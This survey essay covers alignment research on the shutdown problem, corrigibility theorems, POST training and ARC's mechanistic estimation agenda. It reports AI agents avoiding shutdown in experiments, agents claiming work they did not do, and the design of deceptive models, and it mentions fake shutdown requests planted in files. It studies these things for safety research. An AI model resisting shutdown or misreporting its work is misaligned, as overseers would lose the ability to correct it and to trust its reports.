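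The opposite mistake is to reject a proposal because it looks like one that has already failed. One contestant complained that the judges had grouped their entry with the wrong proposals. The entry proposed training a model to generate the predictor's activations from a question and its answer, then working backwards to find the answer that best explained the activations. The contestant argued that hidden messages wouldn't improve the model's score, which depended on how accurately it described the activations and not on how much information the answers carried. A judge realized he had been looking at a different submission by the same person, and agreed that this one seemed more promising than the proposals that steganography defeats. He then suggested another counterexample, closer to the cautious thief, but said he hadn't fully worked it out yet.

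## Proofs that a class of designs fails: the shutdown problem

The counterexamples in the ELK contest defeated families of schemes, but nobody proved that every scheme in those families must fail. Researchers have come closer to such a proof for the *shutdown problem*, the task of designing a capable AI that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't interfere with the button, and otherwise does its job well.

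### Patching a shutdown button

Arbital describes how a developer might try to give a shutdown button to an AI that can rewrite its own code:

1. The developer writes a shutdown function. The AI deletes it, because it can achieve more of its goal by staying on.
2. The developer takes a million points off the AI's score if it deletes the function or stops it from working. The AI lets the function run, but adds another one that restarts it afterwards.
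3. The developer takes off a million points if the AI keeps running after a shutdown. The AI builds a second machine, which pursues the goal while the AI itself is off.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues compared penalties like these to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted a *corrigible* AI, one that tolerates or helps with correction because it has no incentive to resist. They thought failure to produce corrigible agents was sufficient reason to give up on a project or approach.

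### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues studied agents that assign each outcome a number, its *utility*, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal work and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the shutdown button and $U_S$ if somebody does.

This works only if the agent can get the same amount from both functions. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down is worth 0, the agent expects 5, and it can get nearly 10 by disabling the button with little effort. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent expects 15, and it can get 20 by making sure someone presses the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

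*Utility indifference*, an idea that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had set out earlier, adds a correction that keeps the two cases equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyzed, the agent takes an action $a$, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

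$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

The correction $f$ adds the value the agent would have expected from normal work and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. In the example, both cases are now worth 10, so the agent won't give up any value to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because $f$ depends only on the earlier action and can't affect what the agent does next.

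But Soares and colleagues found two counterexamples to their own formula. In one, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Software that obeys the shutdown button takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the value of the normal work from 100 to 99. Machinery that ignores the button would be a disaster in a shutdown, so $U_S$ assigns it a value of −1,000.

| Machinery | Utility if not pressed | $U_S$ if pressed | Correction $f$ | Utility if pressed |
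|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the machinery that ignores the button because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster, however bad the disaster is.

The other counterexample involves a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal work if the button isn't pressed is 10. The correction raises the value of the pressed case to match, so the agent expects 10 either way. It therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button after tails doesn't make heads any more likely. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive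 after tails so that its operators would press it.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder, because the balancing that removes the incentive to tamper with the button also removes the incentive to build obedient machines. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues had proved only that particular formulas fail, but they suspected that no simple combination of $U_N$ and $U_S$ would work and that a solution might mean abandoning utility maximization.

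### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved results about a much wider class of agents. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows that agents will often interfere with the shutdown button if their preferences meet a few conditions, most of which look harmless.

One theorem connects preferences to actions. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed, and these actions differ only in how likely a press becomes. The theorem has six premises:

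- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- Moving probability between two prospects that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are *transitive*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
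- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

An agent like this will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers the future in which the button is pressed. It will therefore reliably leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two futures.

Another theorem shows how rarely that can happen. It keeps the premises about available options and transitivity and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, someone who is indifferent between two identical boxes of chocolates will choose whichever box gains an extra chocolate. More generally, the theorem shows that if the agent has no preference between X and Y, it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y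 to anything worse than X.

Thornley's example is an agent that may discover from 0 to 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. Because the agent prefers more facts for a given shutdown time, each early outcome can be as good as at most one late outcome, so the agent can be indifferent between the outcomes in at most 6 pairs. It has a preference in the other 30 or more, and each of these preferences could be a reason to hasten or delay a shutdown.

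The remaining theorem deals with the hope that interfering will take too much time or effort to be worthwhile. It assumes completeness, transitivity and independence from other options, and that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the shutdown comes. It also assumes the agent is patient enough to sometimes accept less now for more later. In the example, the agent would rather find no facts today and 101 tomorrow than 50 today and none tomorrow. It doesn't mind whether a shutdown comes just before or just after a day with no discoveries. By transitivity, it would rather find nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than find 50 today and then be shut down, so it would give up a day's discoveries to stay on.

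More patient agents will sacrifice more to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent will find 100 facts tomorrow if it stays on, and values each of tomorrow's facts at a fraction $\gamma$ of one today. It will sacrifice up to $100\gamma$ facts today to prevent the shutdown, which is 90 if $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 10 if $\gamma = 0.1$. The impatient agent is easier to switch off, but it will also neglect work that takes a while to produce results. The same trade-off applies to agents that prefer to be shut down, since patient ones will sacrifice more to bring it about.

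### Choosing a premise to drop

A theorem narrows down which part of a design has to change, while a list of failed designs doesn't. Any agent that reliably leaves the button alone in the situations the theorems describe must violate at least one of their premises. Thornley points out that developers therefore can't be more confident that an agent will behave this way than that it violates a premise. If they are 90% sure that it satisfies every premise, they can be at most 10% sure that it won't interfere with the button.

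For each premise, Thornley asked whether developers could train a useful agent that violates it, and whether violating it would make the agent safe to switch off.

| Premise to drop | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Thinking a step ahead | The agent would be useless |
| Preferring better chances of what it prefers | The agent couldn't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Transitivity | It is hard to see how this would protect the button |
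| Not caring about tampering | A trained dislike of tampering may be too narrow or too weak |
| Independence from other options | Utility indifference does this, but has the failures that Soares and colleagues found |
| Patience | The agent loses usefulness as it becomes easier to switch off |
| Completeness | Thornley left this for further work |

Training an agent to dislike tampering, the obvious choice, may not prevent every kind of tampering. An agent that learns not to block someone's path to the shutdown button may still build a decoy button, mislead the person who would press it, or get another agent to interfere. Developers who train against each of these face the patch-resistance problem again, because they can't tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion or a list of specific ones.

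Utility indifference shows the limits of this method. It breaks a premise, so the theorems don't apply to it, but it still produces machines that ignore the button. Breaking a premise is necessary for a solution but not sufficient. In 2024 Thornley found no premise that was clearly both feasible and helpful to drop, but considered dropping completeness promising enough to pursue.

### Why completeness is the obstacle

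*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, explains the difficulty intuitively with an agent that makes money. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent should be willing to make an effort to earn $200 instead of $100. But it shouldn't make any effort to swap either outcome for one in which somebody presses the button. If it were indifferent between $100 and a button press, and between a button press and $200, it would have to be indifferent between $100 and $200, which would make it useless. The desired behavior therefore implies a gap in the agent's preferences, which an ordinary utility maximizer can't have because it gives every outcome a number.

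Such gaps are common in people. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of somebody who might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of three numbers, one for each flavor, can represent these choices.

Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between lives that end at the same time, but none between lives that end at different times. This is supposed to keep the agent from resisting shutdown even if it has a bad goal. An agent that wants paperclips would prefer more paperclips within a given lifetime, but wouldn't spend resources to get a longer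 one.

In practice, an agent doesn't know when it will be shut down. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called *Neutrality+*. If two options X and Y leave the same set of lifetimes $L$ possible, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

$$\sum_{l \in L} v_l(X) > \sum_{l \in L} v_l(Y)$$

where $v_l(X)$ is the expected utility of X if the agent's life has length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear, so the agent acts as if it couldn't affect them.

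Suppose an agent can earn 1 today, and 2 tomorrow if it is still on. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, it has a 10% chance of still being on tomorrow. Blocking the button raises that chance to 90% but takes all of today, so the agent earns nothing today.

| Choice | Earned if shut down after today | Earned if shut down after tomorrow | Ordinary expected value | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
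| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

An ordinary maximizer blocks the button, and a POST agent leaves it alone, because blocking makes every possible lifetime worse.

### Objections to incomplete preferences

Gaps in preferences can make an agent exploitable. Suppose someone prefers mint ice cream with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either one. They might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that noticed this might close its own gaps. Thornley replies that it can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets past events affect present preferences, but an engineer only needs it to be possible for an agent to behave this way.

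Wentworth raises a subtler problem, called *trammelling*. Imagine 100 equally likely futures for the money-making agent. It earns $100 in 40 of them and $200 in 10, and somebody presses the button in the other 50. The agent could arrange for a press in 20 of the $100 futures and prevent the press in 20 of the 50 futures that had one, earning $200 in each of those. The number of futures with a press stays at 50, but the number with $200 rises from 10 to 30. The agent hasn't traded presses for money overall, but in 40 futures it has decided whether the button gets pressed, which the button was meant to let people decide.

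Thornley answered in the comments that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference that already exists. Interfering with the button uses time and energy that the agent could have put toward its goal, so a suitably trained agent already prefers not to interfere. Wentworth had also become fairly optimistic, but he replied that giving an agent a different decision rule doesn't guarantee that its behavior will keep the necessary gaps. Thornley's answer also depends on interference always using some resources. If an agent could disable the button without using any, the sums in its decision rule might be equal, and it would then have no reason to refrain.

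The proposal also leaves out Soares and colleagues' requirement that an agent make sure any new agents it builds can be shut down too. Thornley sets this requirement aside to concentrate on the agent itself, so solving Thornley's problem wouldn't necessarily prevent the last failure in Arbital's story.

Other researchers depart from the pattern in different ways. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), accept an agent that wants to be shut down. If it ever escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn its developers. It might manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson don't consider this worry very serious. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an agent that has preference gaps, is unsure what people want, and has utilities in which one consideration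 can outweigh any amount of another.

### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley's training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. The agent plays a series of rounds in identical environments, and can't remember which lengths it chose before. In round $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

$$r = \lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, $a$ is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of this length. With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that has chosen the long life three times in a row gets about 0.85 of the basic reward for choosing it again and 1.17 for choosing the short one. Since it can't remember its choices, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much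 as possible.

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), trained simple agents this way in a gridworld, a small game played on squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to neural networks and a language model, and tested them on layouts or prompts not used in training. They measured *neutrality* by how evenly an agent divides its choices between lengths, and *usefulness* by the share of available coins it collects, given the length it chose. With two possible lengths, a perfect score is 1 on both. The gridworld agents scored about 0.75 on each and were 11–18% more useful than agents with ordinary rewards, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorizing the training layouts. The language model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

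A harder test is whether models trained on these games will pay to influence a shutdown in a different setting. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. Before training, influencing the shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts. After training, it was the most likely choice on at most 1%. This is good evidence that the training generalizes, but Thornley's argument concerns agents that never pay, and the trained Qwen model still pays 30% of the time.

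In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the usefulness score leaves out a large loss. In one of the gridworlds, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short life, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent does each half the time and collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4. If the distant coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100, and its usefulness score would still be 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the average number of coins is closer to what people mean by usefulness, but rewarding it would teach the agent to prefer a longer life. The size of the loss in practice depends on how often an agent has to extend its own operation to do a good job. For many tasks, people can decide whether to keep the agent running, so the loss may be much smaller than in the gridworld.

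### Barriers in complexity theory

Computer scientists have used similar theorems to decide which methods to give up on when trying to settle whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Several results show that whole families of proof techniques can't settle the question.

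One of these barriers is *relativization*. Many proofs about computers relativize, which means they still work if every computer is given the same *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. No relativizing proof can settle whether P equals NP, because it would have to give the same answer with both oracles. Similarly, training on labels fails against the human simulator because it gives the same result in two cases that it has to distinguish.

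Under this barrier, the question could still be answered, but only by a proof that uses some fact about computation that an oracle can disrupt. Researchers found techniques that do this, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used one to prove a major theorem about interactive proofs, even though the theorem fails with some oracles. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson described a stronger barrier that also blocks these newer techniques. So dropping the right premise led to progress but didn't solve the original problem.

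Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the *natural proofs* barrier in the 1990s. One way to separate P from NP is to show that some problem in NP has no small circuits, meaning that no reasonably small network of logic gates can solve it. Many attempts look for a property that a computer can check fairly quickly from a function's full table of values, that a good share of random functions have, and that no function with small circuits has. The barrier depends on a widely accepted but unproved assumption from cryptography, that some functions with small circuits are practically indistinguishable from random ones. A property of this kind would distinguish them, so if the assumption is true, no such property exists.

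Thornley's theorems similarly let a researcher reject many designs without examining each one. But while a mathematician can usually tell whether a proof relativizes by reading it, developers can't read a neural network this way and have to infer from its behavior whether its preferences are complete.

### When the reward depends only on text

A more recent paper on training from human feedback, *The Compliance Gap* (2026), considers a system whose users care only about what it does, while its reward depends only on what it writes. The same text can accompany different behavior. If users ask an agent to read 20 files before editing any of them, an agent that reads only three can report that it read all 20 and get the same reward as an agent that did read them all.

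The paper's theorem is that such systems will, on average, promise more compliance than they deliver. The proof needs a further assumption that training favors whatever sounds helpful, which is already close to the conclusion. Without that assumption, there is still a weaker but important result that no adjustment to a reward based only on the text can make it favor the agent that did the reading. This applies to any developer whose raters see only the final message. It stops applying if the raters also see a log of the files the agent opened, so the obvious premise to drop is that the reward depends only on the text, and dropping it is fairly easy.

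### Idealized agents and trained models

Thorstad mainly criticizes the premises of Thornley's theorems. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down if asked. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also care whether it has defied them. Such an agent violates the premise that tampering doesn't matter to it. Thorstad grants that it may be hard to build an AI that always does what people want, but thinks that sometimes failing to do so is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

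Soares and colleagues had partly anticipated the point about evidence. They imagined an AI that tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Learning from requests helps only if the AI interprets them correctly. Thorstad and Thornley also address different questions. Thorstad suggests that an AI may well turn out to respect shutdown requests. Even if it does, developers may be unable to verify this in advance, which is Thornley's concern.

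Thorstad's criticism is stronger against a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. For each goal that favors shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that fit the data equally well and favor staying on, so most of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that this treats training as if it taught nothing about new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake the first time it encounters one. The theorem can be correct and still reveal little about real models, because their training doesn't fit the assumption.

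Experiments on language models are also hard to match to the theorems. In a study Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve math problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88–95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly what to do. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. That is hard to explain if the models were trying to preserve themselves, and suggests they were mostly trying to finish the task.

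Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested this on a larger scale in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gave the agents a way to check that each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8–3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. The highest rate for any single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on working. One of them, Kimi K3, responded to a warning about its budget by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

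Wanting to finish the task fits the theorems reasonably well, since an agent with unfinished work prefers the future in which it stays on. But on the tasks where Qwen did worst, the most common explanation across all the models was that the request looked suspicious. An agent can refuse for this reason without any preference about when it shuts down, so training it to have gaps in its preferences might not help. Being able to check requests did help, since without it non-compliance on the same tasks rose from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. When the researchers planted fake requests in files that the agents read, Fable 5 stopped for only 1 of 32 and Qwen for none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. The agent in Thornley's theorems always knows what the button is and whether someone has pressed it. Real agents often have to work that out, and the theorems don't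 provide the patch needed for this part of the problem.

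## How one research programme changed course after repeated counterexamples

By the end of the ELK contest in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had counterexamples to all the main families of training penalties that were supposed to favor honest reporters, and it stopped looking for such a penalty. By late 2026, much of its work was on what looks like a completely different problem, estimating the average output of a neural network without running it. ARC has published its plans, forecasts and setbacks, so outsiders can check whether the changes were progress in Lakatos's sense.

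### From penalties to explanations

The replacement was *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which grew out of the idea of examining why a model's answers are consistent with one another. If developers had an explanation that a computer could use for why the vault's camera normally shows a diamond, they could check whether it also explains why the diamond appears in a new video.

ARC kept its goal of a method that works even if the model is trying to deceive people. It also kept the assumption that people will never fully understand a large model, so the explanations are for an algorithm to read.

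The model for these explanations is the *heuristic argument*, which mathematicians use to estimate things they haven't proved. About 1 in $\ln N$ numbers near $N$ is prime. If the primality of $N$ and of $N+2$ were independent, both would be prime for about 1 in $(\ln N)^2$ values of $N$, or 1 in 191 near a million. The true rate is closer to 1 in 145, partly because $N$ and $N+2$ are either both odd or both even, which a better argument takes into account. ARC's guiding belief, the *no-coincidence principle*, is that any surprising mathematical fact, including one about what a neural network does, has an explanation of this kind.

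In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three steps: define heuristic arguments precisely, find explanations for what models do, and check whether a particular case has the usual explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months and thought the second was the main technical risk. But it later set aside the general definition, and in 2026 it still had no precise conjecture for the third step. In a comment on ARC's later overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, one reader objected that the whole plan relied on heuristic explanations without results to justify it.

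ARC also wanted to use explanations to estimate the probability of very rare behavior. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used a model's internals did this better than naive sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it could hope to prove results.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set a measurable goal for explanations of models. Suppose developers have a program that recognizes catastrophic outputs, and they want to train a model until it almost never produces one. They must estimate how often it does. If a catastrophe happens once in $10^{18}$ random inputs, they will almost certainly never see one by running the model and counting. Now suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each true for one input in a million, and an explanation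 of the model shows that the conditions are independent. The developers can then estimate the three probabilities from roughly three million samples and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that an estimator with a good explanation can always do at least as well as random sampling. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$, let $\pi$ be the explanation, and let $G$ be the estimator. In the first version, there is always an explanation, at most about as long as $\theta$, that lets the estimator achieve

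$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The right-hand side is the squared error that people should expect if they average $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. For example, if a network outputs 1 on 49% of inputs and 0 on the rest, 10,000 runs typically give an answer within about half a percentage point. The estimator has to match that with the same amount of computation. It must also be *mechanistic*, which means roughly that it deduces the average from the network's structure instead of extrapolating from examples.

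ARC described the counterexample in the same article. The explanation can just contain the average, which the estimator then copies to get a perfect score, although neither captures anything about how the network works.

To prevent this, ARC gave the network a second input $c$, the *context*, and required accuracy on average over randomly chosen contexts:

$$E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

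The explanation has to be the same for every context. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about $10^{30}$ averages to predict, too many for an explanation the size of a real network to list.

### Whether the repair is ad hoc

Random contexts correct the assumption behind the failure, that a right answer to one question known in advance is evidence of understanding. They also rule out tricks without anyone having to list them, such as storing the answers to the thousand most likely questions. If ARC had instead made an ad hoc patch by banning explanations that contain the average, it would have needed another ban for explanations that contain twice the average.

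The repair also led to new problems. If the context is all the weights of a random network, the explanation has nothing left to describe, so the principle implies that some mechanistic algorithm can match sampling on random networks without an explanation. Researchers can prove or refute this claim. The first version didn't imply it, because the explanation could always supply the answer. The repair was therefore theoretically progressive.

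The drawback is that an estimator that is accurate for typical contexts may be wrong about a question someone picks because it is hard, and "will this model ever cause a catastrophe?" is a very specific question. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, has said that a specific question that takes $n$ bits to write down may need another $n$ bits of explanation.

The bigger weakness is that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", only examples and a rule of thumb. Without that word, the principle would be trivially true, because the estimator could take $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, its explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator finds that the output is 1 on the hundred inputs it checks. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic one would estimate $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because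 it keeps the explanation's average of 0 for the other million or so inputs. Michael Winer, an ARC researcher writing for himself in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), gives the rule as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule also applies to every component of the model, since a deceptive model might have parts that behave well only during testing.

The word "mechanistic" is central to ARC's conjecture but has no definition, which makes it easier to engage in monster-barring, or redefining a term to escape a counterexample. If somebody found a network that no mechanistic method could handle, ARC could loosen the word until some method qualified. ARC hasn't done this, and many of its problems have scores that don't depend on the word, but it will be possible until the word is defined.

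ARC has a second version of the principle because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it. In this version, an algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it, in about the time that training takes. A trained model would cost developers about twice as much. Winer thinks watching the training is probably necessary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could end up like that, nobody could understand the network by studying it after training, but someone who had watched its structure form might.

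### Results for random networks

The principle's main success so far is with *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) set the weights at random and estimated the average output over random inputs.

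Their method tracks *cumulants*, which are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method works like this:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
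3. At each nonlinear function, approximate the function by a short series and calculate the cumulants of the result.
4. After the last layer, report the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated average.

In the simplest case, a neuron receives a number drawn from the standard bell curve and outputs that number if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A formula gives the neuron's average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, while an estimate from averaging 100 random samples is typically off by about 0.06.

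For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ when the required error is small enough. At width 256, that is 256 times faster, apart from constant factors. The proof covers polynomial nonlinear functions, but the method also worked in experiments with the nonlinear functions that real networks use. With two hidden layers, its error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same amount of computation, and with four it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

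The method contains two patches. In the straightforward version, the error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. According to the analysis, this is because cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once are much larger than those that involve different neurons, so they need separate treatment. With both corrections, the theory predicts that the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the network's width and $K$ is the highest order the method tracks. Wu and colleagues measured this decline, then removed the corrections and found that the error stopped shrinking, as predicted. Judged by the standards for a single patch, both are very good.

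The results on rare events are the most directly relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. That many samples would include such an event only about 1% of the time.

ARC has also matched sampling on some other random problems, such as estimating the fraction of random directions that lie on the right side of every plane in a random set. Trained networks are much harder. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and each step of training would be an inductive step. He expects the inductive step to be much more difficult. Hilton also released *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks to use as test cases. The largest that ARC more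 or less fully understood had 32 parameters, whereas leading language models have hundreds of billions or more. The next largest that ARC had studied seriously had 432 parameters, and ARC had failed to understand it fully.

### A contest and a failed conjecture

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to beat its methods on random networks in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. It allowed any method, including sampling, but predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling altogether. It also acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper.

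The first full phase used networks with 32 layers, each 256 neurons wide. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which a participant compiled from published entries with help from a language model, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. Several strong entries were hybrids, including one that used a quick calculation to find the neurons whose behavior was uncertain and then sampled those. Knowledge of the network's structure therefore helped people sample better, even where ARC's own methods did badly.

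For the second phase, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, explaining that they wanted cumulant methods to be more competitive. This looks a little like changing the test to suit ARC's theory, although they were open about it and the theory had always been about wide networks. One team using third and fourth cumulants reported coming within about 25% of the leaders' error in September, although it needed more computation. ARC's prediction is hard to refute, because it concerns the best possible algorithm and there may always be a better one than those tried, but the first phase is still evidence against it.

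ARC also made a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling and keep its total squared error over all budgets finite. Sampling's total is infinite, because averaging $N$ samples gives a squared error proportional to $1/N$, and the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on December 4, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that the conjecture is true for several problems but false in general. An unreleased OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The original principle still stands, since it only requires matching sampling. But the result seems to count against a belief Christiano had expressed a few months earlier, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem.

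### A stopping signal without a date

According to Winer, ARC would need the estimators to align a powerful model, along with a way to detect structure as training creates it, a way to handle real-world inputs, and a precise account of which behavior is good. He considers the last the most neglected part of the agenda.

Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem in detecting structure. He says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Few research groups announce in advance what would count against their approach, and this is to ARC's credit. But Winer doesn't specify which examples, how many attempts or by when, so a researcher who wanted to carry on could always say it was too early to count the next failure. A commitment to explain the 432-parameter network by the end of next year would be a much better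 signal.

Anomaly detection, the part of the plan meant to replace the search for honest reporters, is less developed. Winer says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't begin to explain how it would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

### Matolcsi's obstacles

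David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he became very skeptical of its plans. He puts the full agenda's chance of success at about zero, and reports that his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. ARC recommended his critique to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Matolcsi's greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model should take this regularity in the data as given. But if an explanation can take regularities as given, it might also do so with "the model behaves well whenever people ask it to", and a deceptive model would show the same regularity. ARC hoped that a scoring rule for explanations would direct effort to the right facts, but Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write one. Suppose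 a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. Under a rule that rewards deeper explanations, all the effort might go into rediscovering gravity and none into finding the deception.

A similar problem arises when a model's explanations rely on other agents. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff want it there. "A competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" is the same kind of explanation, and it is true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the video.

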